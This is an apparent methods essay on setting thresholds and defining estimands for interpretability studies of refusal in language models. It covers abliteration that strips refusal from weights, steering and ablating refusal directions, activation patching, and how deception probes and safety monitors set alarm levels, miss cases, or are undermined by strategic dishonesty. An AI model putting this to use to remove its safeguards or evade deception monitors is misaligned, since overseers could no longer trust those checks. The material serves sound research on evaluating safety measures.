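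A cutoff chosen in advance can still be bad. Polley and Dignam describe 605 breast cancer patients whose risk of death varied with the ratio of two types of white blood cell, but not linearly. A model using the full range of values showed a very strong association (p < 0.0001). Splitting the patients at the median ratio hid the association (p = 0.27). Polley and Dignam recommend not dividing such measurements into groups when the question is only whether the marker predicts the outcome.

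### A registered cutoff that caught almost nothing

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) shows both what a registered plan can do and how it can fail. Abliteration is a permanent version of the ablation that Arditi and colleagues used: it removes the refusal direction from a model's weights. People publish the resulting models as "uncensored" and usually claim that nothing else has changed. The paper, a July 2026 draft by an independent researcher, tests that claim and lists its departures from the registered plan.

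Fafuła tested models on a forecasting task that gave them no reason to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of material about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, and predicted whether the shares would rise or fall. It also rated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision. Short-term share price movements are nearly random, so a consistent difference between models would reflect their inclinations rather than their skill.

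The study compared the original and altered versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each of the four versions made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five samples each. Before collecting these decisions, Fafuła registered three predictions:

- The altered models would predict more rises.
- They would give fewer answers with a confidence of 0.45 or less.
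- They would use fewer words of doubt in their confessions.

The predictions about confidence and doubt matched the findings of an earlier pilot. Fafuła later considered that pilot contaminated because it compared two models compressed with different tools.

The prediction about rises held. The altered Gemma predicted rises 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had planned to combine the five samples for each company and week into one consensus decision, but instead analysed the individual decisions and calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks, which Fafuła considers more cautious. The change probably doesn't matter much, because the difference was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks for each family. If each week were an independent coin flip, 16 or more positive weeks would happen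 less than 0.1% of the time.

The prediction about confidence failed because of its cutoff. Every version gave a confidence of 0.45 or less in at most 0.2% of its decisions. The original Gemma never gave one that low, so the altered Gemma could not do so less often, and the prediction could not come true for that family whatever abliteration does to confidence. For Qwen, such answers became rarer by 0.15 percentage points, or about eight decisions in 5,400. The interval excluded zero, so a rule based only on statistical significance would have counted this as a success. Fafuła called the size negligible and reported the prediction as not confirmed.

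After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a cutoff of 0.60. The share of Gemma's answers at or below it rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction, while Qwen still had almost no answers in this range. Gemma's average confidence fell by only 0.008. If the answers that crossed the cutoff account for that fall, they moved by about 0.06 on average. When a model often gives values near the cutoff, a small shift can greatly change the share of answers at or below it.

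The prediction about doubt needed a list of words to count. The plan required Fafuła to freeze the list in a file before the run, but he didn't create the file and finalized the list after the run. The result depends on which words are on the list. The table gives the number of listed words per 100 words of confession.

| Words counted | Gemma, original | Gemma, altered | Qwen, original | Qwen, altered |
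|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, such as "risk" or "doubt" | 3.68 | 2.73 | 3.46 | 1.29 |
| Concession, such as "although" or "despite" | 0.79 | 2.18 | 1.29 | 2.28 |
| Both | 4.47 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 3.57 |

The prediction holds in both families when the list contains only the uncertainty words, but it fails in Gemma when the list includes both kinds of word. Someone who chose the list after seeing these numbers could have reported either verdict, and readers could not have known about the other. Fafuła reported all the versions and labelled the result exploratory.

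The registered plan was therefore partly useful. Readers can see from it that one of the three predictions succeeded, another failed because of an unsuitable cutoff, and the verdict on the third depends on a list written too late. But the paper's central claim is a different one, that abliteration interacts differently with each model, lowering Gemma's confidence and raising Qwen's. That claim needs a new test, because it rests mainly on average confidence, which was not one of the three registered measures, and the shift for Gemma was 0.008. The unsuitable cutoff of 0.45 could also have been avoided by checking the original models' confidence values before running the altered ones, since almost none were that low.

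### Whether the date matters

Some philosophers would object that the date on a threshold is irrelevant. John Worrall, developing an idea of Elie Zahar's, argued that evidence can support a theory that it predates, provided nobody used the evidence to construct the theory. This condition is called use-novelty. The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that it shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explained the extra shift in 1915, and physicists counted this as strong support because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to produce the right number. By the same reasoning, a threshold written after the results can be applied to them fairly if they did not influence the choice of threshold.

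Worrall's argument works when the threshold follows from something the results could not have influenced. If a model chooses between two equally likely answers, guessing gives 50% whether the researcher writes this down before or after the experiment. A developer that has published a limit on how many dangerous requests a monitor may miss could also apply that limit to old data. Similarly, Fafuła discarded and repeated the first run of the altered Gemma because a faulty template had garbled the instructions the model received. The fault was in the text of the prompts, so it would have justified repeating the run whatever the model had predicted.

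Mayo goes further and allows some claims that researchers build directly from the data, because she judges a claim by how easily the procedure behind it could have produced a false one. A teacher who reports the class average on an exam, for example, constructs that claim from her students' scores, but adding up the scores and averaging them would hardly ever give a wrong answer.

Independent grounds often don't settle the threshold, because different grounds can support different thresholds. For a single layer with a standard error of 5 points, a team could defend a threshold of 5 points as the smallest change users would notice, 8.2 points as the value a useless direction exceeds only 5% of the time, or 10 points as two standard errors. Each reason is respectable and doesn't depend on the result. But a team that sees 6 points and then justifies the 5-point threshold by what users would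 notice has in effect used the lowest threshold it could defend, which a useless direction would pass 16% of the time.

An independent threshold also does not correct for selection. In the example of 20 independent layers, at least one useless layer would reach the 8-point threshold 68% of the time, even if that threshold came from an industry standard published years earlier. The team would also need independent grounds for choosing the layer, the prompts, the metric and the rest of the specification.

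Readers can seldom check whether the results influenced a threshold. As in Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths, the answer depends on what the researchers would have written if the results had been different, and they may not know that themselves. A public, dated record helps because results cannot have influenced a threshold recorded before they existed, although similar results from a pilot might have. The psychologist Mark Rubin, a critic of pre-registration, has argued more generally that readers can judge a test's severity without knowing when the researchers planned it.

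Researchers who set a threshold or cutoff late can still make it easier to judge. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, accepts that they need a preliminary look at the data to make many choices sensibly. It asks them to state which choices they made in advance and which they made afterwards. Researchers can also release the underlying measurements. Fafuła published all 21,600 decisions with their stated confidence, so a reader who distrusts both 0.45 and 0.60 can calculate the result at any other cutoff.

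## Defining the quantity to be estimated

An 8-point threshold is hard to interpret unless the team specifies what the points measure. They could measure a rise in refusals of harmless requests or a fall in refusals of harmful ones, relative to either the unaltered model or one steered along a random direction. Each combination is a different estimand, and the same steering direction can meet the threshold for one but not another.

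### Estimand, estimator and estimate

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if researchers could compute it exactly. An estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data, and an estimate is the number the procedure returns.

Suppose a team wants to know how much more often a model would refuse its users' harmless requests if the team added a candidate direction at layer 14. That difference, taken over all such requests, is the estimand. One estimator is to draw 200 requests at random, run each with and without the direction, and subtract the refusal rate without it from the rate with it. If the result is 9 percentage points, that is the estimate. A different sample of 200 requests would probably give a different estimate of the same estimand.

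Some of the choices that Mahale varied in searching for a circuit, such as the seed that selects the prompts, affect only the estimator. But changing the metric or ablation operator changes the quantity being estimated, so two specifications that differ in this way can disagree without either being wrong.

Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) made a similar point to social scientists in *What Is Your Estimand?*. They ask researchers to begin with a theoretical estimand, defined without reference to any statistical model. Researchers then link it to an empirical estimand, defined in terms of observable data, and only afterwards choose a method of estimation. In a study of refusal, the theoretical estimand might be how far refusal depends on the model's representation of harm, and the empirical estimand might be the change in refusals when researchers remove a particular vector. Linking the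 two requires assuming that the vector represents harm and nothing else. Arditi and colleagues' experiments measured the empirical quantity but did not settle whether this assumption holds.

### What the evidence can identify

More data makes an estimate more precise but may not settle the estimand's value. An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every value but one. Sometimes the evidence can only narrow the possibilities to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart using the available ways of interacting with the model. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

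A probe's accuracy does not identify a causal effect. The activations at layer 14 might cause refusal, or an earlier layer might encode something that affects both those activations and refusal. A probe on layer 14 could be equally accurate in both cases, even with a million prompts, but intervening on the layer 14 activations can distinguish the two cases.

Joshi and colleagues sort such questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs:

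- **Association.** Do the activations predict refusal? If so, researchers can say that refusal is readable from this layer.
- **Intervention.** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they can say that it does under the conditions they tested. They can't yet say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks.
- **Counterfactual.** For one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change in activations would have made the model refuse? An answer applies to that run and may not carry over to other prompts.

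Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one, but many useful claims are on the lowest rung. A developer who wants to detect dangerous requests needs activations that predict danger, whether or not they cause anything. Advocates of "pragmatic interpretability" judge methods by progress on measurable proxies rather than by whether they explain the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that causal inference helps researchers specify when success on a proxy should carry over to new conditions. Success may not carry over to jailbreaks, for example, because people design them to defeat safeguards that work on ordinary prompts.

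### Five attributes borrowed from clinical trials

The International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1), offers a detailed template for writing down the estimand of a drug trial. It addresses a choice that trial reports often left vague. Suppose some patients in a trial of a pain drug also take another painkiller. The sponsor might want to know how the drug affects pain whatever else patients take, or how it would affect pain if no other painkiller were available. These are different estimands, and an analyst who doesn't choose between them can end up estimating neither.

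ICH calls the extra painkiller an intercurrent event, meaning something that happens after treatment starts and affects how to interpret the measurements or whether they exist. An estimand specifies five attributes: the treatment, the population, the variable, how to handle intercurrent events, and a summary for the whole population. The table lists their equivalents in an interpretability study.

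| Attribute in a trial | Counterpart in interpretability | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and alternative | Intervention and comparison | Add a direction of fixed length at layer 14, or change nothing |
| Population | Model and prompt population | One named chat model, and harmless English requests like those its users send |
| Variable | Outcome score | 1 if a careful human reader would call the answer a refusal, otherwise 0 |
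| Intercurrent events | Rules for disrupted outputs | Incoherent text does not count as a refusal, and the team reports how often it occurs |
| Population-level summary | Summary | Difference between the two refusal rates |

The template needed interpretation even in medicine. In December 2025, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues listed topics that still required clarification, in a document with the same title as ICH's.

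Interpretability researchers can measure an intervention's effect on each prompt, because they can run a model on the same prompt with and without the intervention and hold any randomness in its sampling fixed. This is a large advantage over clinical trials, which have to compare different patients because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it.

The choice of summary statistic determines how much of an intervention's effect a study reports. Suppose that, among 100 prompts, intervening on a direction in the model's activations turns ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals. The refusal rate hasn't changed, but 20% of the responses have switched. The change in refusal rate is what a team needs to test whether the direction makes the model more cautious, but it would mislead a team testing whether the model uses the direction when deciding whether to refuse.

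### Prompts and interventions as distributions

All of this fits a general formula from Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ is the estimand, $X$ is a prompt drawn from a declared distribution $D$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a declared distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the outcome score. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all prompts and interventions that $D$ and $\Pi$ describe. $Y$ can be a difference between two runs on the same prompt.

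The quantity being estimated depends on the prompt distribution $D$. Suppose removing a direction lowers the refusal rate by 80 percentage points on bluntly worded harmful requests and by 10 points on disguised ones. The average effect is 73 points if 90% of the prompts in a benchmark are blunt, but 45 points if half are. A team that reports the effect "on harmful requests" without describing the mixture has not said which average it was trying to estimate.

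Changing $\Pi$ also changes the claim. If a team always steers at layer 14, $\Pi$ contains one intervention. Suppose the direction raises refusals by 30 points there, but by only 4, 9, 8 and 4 points at layers 12, 13, 15 and 16. A team that draws one of the five layers at random for each test estimates the average effect across them, which is 11 points. These results support "steering at layer 14 produces refusal" much better than "steering in the middle layers produces refusal".

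In one of Asiaee's experiments, whether a simplified network looked faithful to the original depended on $\Pi$. The original network recognised handwritten digits, and the simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of those units' values in both networks with values from another image, and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer. They agreed in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

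### Three estimands in "this direction causes refusal"

The sentence "this direction causes refusal" could refer to at least three quantities. Let $R(x, i)$ be 1 if the model refuses prompt $x$ under intervention $i$ and 0 if it does not. Let $v$ be the candidate direction and $U$ a random direction of the same length. Then

$$\theta_{\text{remove}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\,[R(X, \text{no change}) - R(X, \text{remove } v)]$$

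$$\theta_{\text{add}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\,[R(X, \text{add } v) - R(X, \text{no change})]$$

$$\theta_{\text{excess}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\,[R(X, \text{add } v) - R(X, \text{add } U)]$$

The next table gives invented results for three directions in a model that normally refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The researchers add direction C and its random comparison directions at a much greater length than the others.

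| Direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition | Harmless requests refused after adding a random direction | Effect of removal | Effect of addition | Excess over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6% | 5% | 75 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| B | 91% | 62% | 5% | 4 points | 60 points | 57 points |
| C | 90% | 47% | 44% | 5 points | 45 points | 3 points |

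The model seems to need direction A to refuse, but A alone does not make it refuse harmless requests. Direction B can trigger refusal, but the model refuses harmful requests nearly as often without it. Adding direction C has a large effect, but so does adding almost any vector of the same length. A researcher could write that each direction causes refusal and cite a large effect for each.

Adding and ablating real directions can also give different results. Joad and colleagues' 11 directions had nearly the same effect when added, and only ablation separated the kinds of refusal.

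The third estimand also depends on how researchers match the random direction. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight open models could report changes to their own activations, and found that none did better than chance. Ferrara argues that a random direction of equal length is too weak a control, because most random directions lie nearly at right angles to the features the model uses and so disturb the model less. The alternative is to lengthen the random direction until it disturbs the model's output as much as the candidate does. Ferrara achieved this match for only one of the eight models and overshot it for another.

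In a study of refusal, matching by impact will remove part of the effect the team wants to estimate if the measure of impact includes changes in refusal. The team could measure impact on unrelated text instead, but it would have to say so, because the excess over a random direction of equal length is a different estimand from the excess over one of equal impact.

### Interactions in activation patching

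*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard activation patching procedure measures a component's own effect together with its interactions with the rest of the model.

Researchers usually patch between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. They can run the model on the clean prompt and insert the component's corrupted activation, which is called noising and is the usual default. Or they can run it on the corrupted prompt and insert the clean activation, which is called denoising. Write $Y(p, q)$ for the model's score when the component's activation comes from prompt $q$ and the rest of the model runs on prompt $p$, with $c$ for clean and $k$ for corrupted. Then

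$$\text{NIE} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,k), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(k,c) - Y(k,k)$$

Noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE). The difference between them is the interaction, INT, so that

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

The interaction is zero if the component's contribution simply adds to that of the rest of the model. It is positive if the component contributes more when the rest of the model is also run on the clean prompt, and negative if it contributes less.

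Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, using 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompt contained no repeated name. The score was the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), labelled L9H9, helps copy the right name into the answer. Its PIE was +2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, but its interaction was −2.281, so the standard procedure gave it an NIE of only +0.294 and ranked it twelfth. Four backup heads with a similar function ranked between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

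Switching to the PIE does not solve the problem. Earlier work had shown that the circuit includes nine other heads that help identify the repeated name. Their PIEs were close to zero because a corrupted prompt without a repeated name contains nothing for them to detect. They ranked between 19th and 139th by PIE, but all nine were in the top 26 by NIE.

Scores for single heads also failed to predict the effects of groups. Replacing the activations of the circuit's 26 heads with corrupted ones lowered the score by about 4.8, but doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Replacing them lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's heads had also been replaced. The size and even the sign of a group's effect can therefore depend on the state of the other heads.

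The size of the problem depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE correlated at 0.919. With the prompts that contained no repeated name, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues analysed only one task in detail, in an old model, and did not test refusal. But the decomposition applies to any component that researchers patch in this way.

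The invented directions A and B show the same asymmetry. A direction is removed while the rest of the model is processing a harmful request, and added while it is processing a harmless one. A resembles a component with a positive interaction, which matters only in the right context, and B resembles a component with a negative one. A plan for a patching study therefore has to specify the direction of patching and the corrupted prompts, because "the component's causal effect" specifies neither.

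### Incoherent text, broken formats and disputed labels

Strong interventions sometimes make a model produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. The coherence check in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found one such case. The rule for handling such text is part of the estimand because it can greatly change the result.

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 5. After researchers remove a direction, it refuses 30, complies with 40 and produces incoherent text for 30. All 5 requests it originally complied with still receive coherent text.

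| Rule | Before removal | After removal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count incoherent text as not refusing | 95% refused | 30% refused | 65 points |
| Keep only the 70 requests with coherent text in both runs | 93% refused | 43% refused | 50 points |
| Count only coherent compliance | 5% complied | 40% complied | 35 points |

ICH calls the first of these a treatment policy strategy, which uses the outcome whether or not the disruption occurred. The second, a principal stratum strategy, uses only the group in which the disruption would not occur under either condition. In a trial this usually requires strong assumptions, because researchers cannot observe how a patient would have fared on the other treatment, but they can run a model under both conditions. However, the intervention affects which requests remain, so two directions may be judged on different requests. The third, a composite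 strategy, treats the disruption as a failure. It suits a team that wants to know whether removing the direction gives users access to dangerous answers, because incoherent text does not provide such answers.

ICH describes two further strategies. Researchers could score the text only up to the point where it breaks down, or ask what the model would have written had it remained coherent. The second requires a clearly defined scenario in which the model stays coherent, and there may not be one. Weaker steering would keep the text coherent, but it is a different intervention.

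Format failures need a similar rule. ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data, which are measurements that would have been meaningful but were not collected. A server crash halfway through a run leaves missing data, and the team can repeat the run. But if the intervention makes a model ignore the requested format, the malformed output is a result. Ferrara counts malformed output as an outcome, runs the main analyses with and without it, and reports how often it occurs in each condition. Other failures come from the set-up. One of Ferrara's models began with a chain of reasoning that could exceed its 512-token limit, so the scorer may have scored the reasoning instead of a final answer.

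Judges can disagree about coherent text too. The definition of the estimand should specify whose verdict determines the outcome, because a language model used as a judge is normally part of the estimator. The judge's errors distort the result most when the intervention changes how often they occur. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of blunt refusals but only 60% of polite evasions, and never mistakes an answer for a refusal. If steering turns every refusal into an evasion while the true refusal rate stays at 90%, the measured rate falls from 85.5% to 54%. The team would report a drop of more than 30 percentage points in a refusal rate that hadn't changed. To guard against this, the team can have people label a sample of responses from every condition without knowing which condition each came from. It can also calculate the results twice, counting every disputed response as a refusal and then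 counting none of them, and report both.

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that refuse equally well can differ in the dangerous concepts available inside them. The method turned each activation into a list of 20 likely words. One language-model judge decided whether each word was relevant to the request, and another decided whether it named a harmful goal or method rather than, for example, a warning. Neither judge knew which model a word came from. Human annotators checked 700 pairs of prompt and word, and their labels agreed on 94.0% of the 100 pairs coded twice, under a tolerance rule fixed beforehand. This supports the relevance judgements, but the audit did not cover the second judge's labels, on which the study's main count also depends.

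### What counts as one independent observation

An estimate needs a measure of uncertainty, which depends on how many independent observations the estimate is based on. Repeated measurements of the same thing add less information than the same number of independent observations would.

Suppose a team tests 500 prompts, made by rewording each of 25 basic requests in 20 ways. If the model treats rewordings alike, the results within a family of prompts are correlated. With $m$ prompts per family and a correlation of $r$ between members of a family, the effective number of prompts is

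$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the 500 prompts give about as much information as 48 independent ones. For a refusal rate of 20%, the standard error is then 5.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if the team treats all 500 as independent. If the model always treats rewordings identically, the team effectively has 25 independent observations.

The relevant unit depends on the population the claim is about. For a claim about how one model handles a kind of request, the unit is usually the prompt family. Sampling several answers to each prompt with different random seeds gives a better measurement of that prompt but adds no new prompts. Measuring the same prompts at 30 layers doesn't add any either.

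The unit of analysis for a claim about the effects of training is the training run. Yang and colleagues compared models that received safety training directly with models that first trained on 1,000 harmful examples and then received the same safety training. They used 800 prompts and many layers, but treated only the three training runs at each model size as replications, and described the layers and positions as a measurement grid. This makes the estimate less precise, because with three runs a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with about 2 for a large sample. The largest average gap, in the middle-sized model, was 0.106 dangerous words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists.

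In a study that makes claims about language models in general, each model counts as one observation, and few studies include enough models. Ferrara made more than 78,000 measurements on models from seven laboratories, but limits the conclusion to the models measured and does not extend it to open models in general. Models also share training data and methods, so testing several versions from one company may provide little more information than testing one. A team with three models can name them, report each result separately and leave the broader claim to others.

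### What exploration may settle

ICH warns against letting the available data and methods determine the estimand, and asks researchers to start from the purpose of the trial. In a study of safety behaviour, several parts of the estimand should therefore come from the safety question. If a developer wants to know whether a monitor will catch disguised requests for dangerous help, that question determines which model to test, which requests belong in $D$ and what counts as a miss. It also determines how to treat incoherent answers, since that depends on whether they would harm anyone. The smallest effect worth acting on, which bears on the threshold, should also come from the safety question.

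Exploration is the right way to decide how to intervene and measure. The team can find out which layer, token position and extraction method work best, and how strongly it can steer before the text becomes incoherent. It can check the judge against human readers and estimate how similar results are within prompt families, to work out how many families it needs. It can also check that the outcome varies at all, which would have ruled out Fafuła's confidence cutoff.

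The boundary is less clear for $\Pi$. If the claim is only that *some* intervention can control refusal, the team may choose the intervention during exploration, and the confirmatory test then covers only that intervention. But if the claim is that the model normally uses a direction when it refuses, the team can't keep just the layer or the corrupted prompts that gave the largest effect, because those choices are part of the claim.

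Exploration can also show that the original estimand cannot be estimated reliably. ICH expects researchers to revise the estimand until it is relevant and they can estimate it reliably. A team might find that its direction works on blunt requests but that it has too few disguised ones for a useful estimate. It can then limit $D$ to blunt requests before the confirmatory test if it also limits its claim to them, but the result will not answer the developer's question about disguised requests.

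## Setting a threshold before the confirmatory test

Once a team has defined its estimand, it has to decide how large the estimate must be to support the claim. It can base this threshold on the smallest effect that matters for safety, the method's result when there is no effect, its result on a case with a known effect, the rate of false alarms the team can tolerate, or the precision the sample allows. Each basis supports a different claim, and most registered tests need more than one.

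### The smallest effect that matters

Suppose a developer would abandon a steering method if it raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 8 percentage points. A threshold of 8 points then supports the claim that the effect is large enough to act on, provided the team requires the whole confidence interval to lie above it. An estimate of 9 points with an interval from 3 to 15 would pass if the team checked only the estimate, but the true effect could easily be too small to act on.

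Researchers can set such thresholds for behaviour because they can describe the consequences of a refusal or a missed warning, but they can rarely set them for internal quantities. Nobody knows what harm would follow if the cosine between two directions rose from 0.2 to 0.3, so any threshold for a "meaningful" cosine is a guess.

An effect can also matter but be too small to test. If people send a monitored model a million dangerous requests a year, a rise in the monitor's miss rate from 1% to 1.1% lets through another 1,000. A test would need about 163,000 dangerous requests in each condition to detect that rise 80% of the time.

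### What the method returns when there is nothing to find

Null calibration measures what a method returns when the effect is absent. In a steering experiment, the team can add random directions of the same length as the candidate, measure how much each changes the model's behaviour, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. Passing this threshold shows that the candidate has more effect than most random directions of that length, but not that the effect is large or that the direction represents what the team thinks it does.

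The team needs at least 19 random directions, because a useless candidate has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19. With five random directions, it has a 1 in 6 chance of beating them all.

Steering a model in a random direction can have almost no effect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards behaviours such as concision and initiative, and used a language model to score the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. In a small check with one random seed, a random direction moved the scores by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

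But random directions can also have a larger effect than the candidate. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an experiment in which steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a harm direction flipped 23% of its replies, which looked like a causal effect. A later run compared the harm direction with 20 random directions of the same length, and this time the harm direction flipped no replies. The random directions flipped 61% of replies at half strength and 83% at full strength (at the 95th percentile), by pushing many replies that had started near the dividing line across it.

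Researchers also have to choose which kind of random direction to use. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. A covariance-matched null draws random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations, so it is usually a stricter comparison than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. It can be too strict when one dimension dominates. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension holds 59% of the variance, so nearly all the matched random directions point along it. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each random direction lay inside a particular subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a 95th percentile of 0.92, which left little room for any direction to score higher.

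The two common corrections can give conflicting results. In one comparison, after every dimension was rescaled to the same variance, the refusal direction scored 0.20, above its controls at 0.10. When the dominant dimensions were removed instead, it scored 0.21, below controls of 0.45 to 0.55. A plan that specifies only a comparison with random directions therefore doesn't determine whether the refusal direction passes the test.

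Language models that judge outputs also need a null, and the natural one is a judge that gives every output the most common label. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) compared a model's judgements of 54 outputs with the author's labels. Agreement ranged from 66.7% to 98.1% depending on the type of label. On safety risk, however, the judge agreed with the author less often than a constant label would have, and it recognised none of the outputs the author had marked as risky. If risky outputs are rare, a judge that never finds one can still pass a threshold of 90% agreement.

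### Positive controls

A positive control shows that the method can detect an effect that is there. Without one, a failed test could mean that the effect is absent or that the method is too weak to find it. For example, almost none of the answers from Fafuła's models had a confidence as low as the registered cutoff. Questions that ought to make any model unsure would have shown whether the models' confidence fell that low when it should.

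The control should be about as strong as the effect the team hopes to find. If steering along a known refusal direction raises refusals by 60 points, the method can detect an effect of that size but might still miss a 12-point one. The team can repeat the steering at several lower strengths to find out how small an effect the method can detect.

When a control has a known correct answer, its threshold needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Reblitz-Richardson split the signal along a refusal direction in OLMo-3 into contributions from the model's components. The sum of the contributions should have equalled the real signal, giving a ratio of 1.0. The original rule required a ratio of at least 0.90, so a result of 3.05 passed. The calculation had left out a normalisation step, and including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. The revised rule accepts only ratios between 0.90 and 1.10.

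Circuit researchers already had tests that combined null calibration with positive controls. In 2024, Shi and colleagues published formal hypothesis tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Some of the tests compare the circuit with randomly drawn ones. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The circuits that researchers had built into a model served as positive controls and met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

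### Alarm levels for deception probes

A deception probe scores each response, and a monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cutoff. This cutoff applies to individual responses, so the claim that the probe works needs a separate threshold.

A team can set the alarm level by running the probe on ordinary conversations, where deception should be rare, and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. This estimates the false alarm rate in similar conversations, but not how much deception the probe catches. So the plan could also require the probe to catch at least 80% of deceptive responses in new scenarios, without changing the alarm level.

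Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare deception is and how many alarms people can check. Suppose 1 in 10,000 responses is deceptive and the probe catches 80% of them. In a million responses, it will raise 80 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If reviewers can read only 1,000 alarms, the team needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

The calibration sample also has to be large. With 1,000 ordinary conversations, a team would put the alarm level at the tenth-highest score. The true false-alarm rate at that level could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

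The training data make calibration harder. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) followed the approach of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) and trained probes on 306 pairs of examples. Each pair used the same true statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers chose the layer on a separate dataset and averaged the scores over all the tokens in a response. A probe trained this way might respond to role-play as well as to deception. If so, a threshold set on factual questions would produce many more false alarms on fiction. Averaging could also hide a short lie in a long answer.

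*Caught in the Act* (2025) tested linear deception probes on six models and checked whether the probes had learned to detect deception or only something correlated with it. One check was to remove the direction a probe had found, look for another, and repeat. This helps researchers interpret the probe, but they still have to measure its false alarms on the kinds of conversation it will monitor.

### Precision and the minimum detectable effect

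The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a planned test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is about 2.8 standard errors. A team can use it to decide whether the study is worth running. If the smallest effect that matters is 8 points and the minimum detectable effect is 20, the study will probably miss effects that matter.

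The minimum detectable effect helps researchers decide how much data to collect. Using it as the threshold for the verdict causes errors, because an estimate needs to be only 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, which can be less than the minimum detectable effect. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, also by Reblitz-Richardson, removing a direction associated with moral judgement raised the refusal rate by 12 points more than removing random directions did (95% interval 6 to 19). Reblitz-Richardson rightly counted the effect as detected, although it was smaller than the registered minimum detectable effect of 14 points.

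In an early analysis from the same research programme, using 11 pairs of prompts, one patch had an effect above the minimum detectable effect and another did not. Reblitz-Richardson mistakenly took this as a difference in kind. Two effects can fall on opposite sides of a threshold without differing reliably from each other, as 13 and 15 might if the threshold were 14. A direct comparison of the effects with 23 pairs did not support the original conclusion.

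Collecting more data won't always help. Before repeating an experiment on Llama-3.1, Reblitz-Richardson used saved results to calculate what a larger sample would achieve, and found that no feasible sample was large enough. The model already refused most of the harmful requests, so adding harm could hardly raise its refusals further, and the experiment needed a different measurement.

### A procedure with invented numbers

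Suppose a team has found a direction that seems to make a chat model refuse harmless requests. In exploration, the best setting raised the refusal rate by 25 percentage points. Some of that increase may be luck, since the team picked the best of several settings, so it expects a true effect of about 18 points. It then sets the threshold as follows.

| Step | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
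| Run 200 random directions of the same length on exploratory requests | The 95th percentile is a rise of 6 points | Start from 6 |
| Add a margin | The 95th percentile varies by up to 4 points between types of request | Threshold of 10 points |
| Compare with the smallest effect that matters | 8 points | Keep 10, the stricter value |
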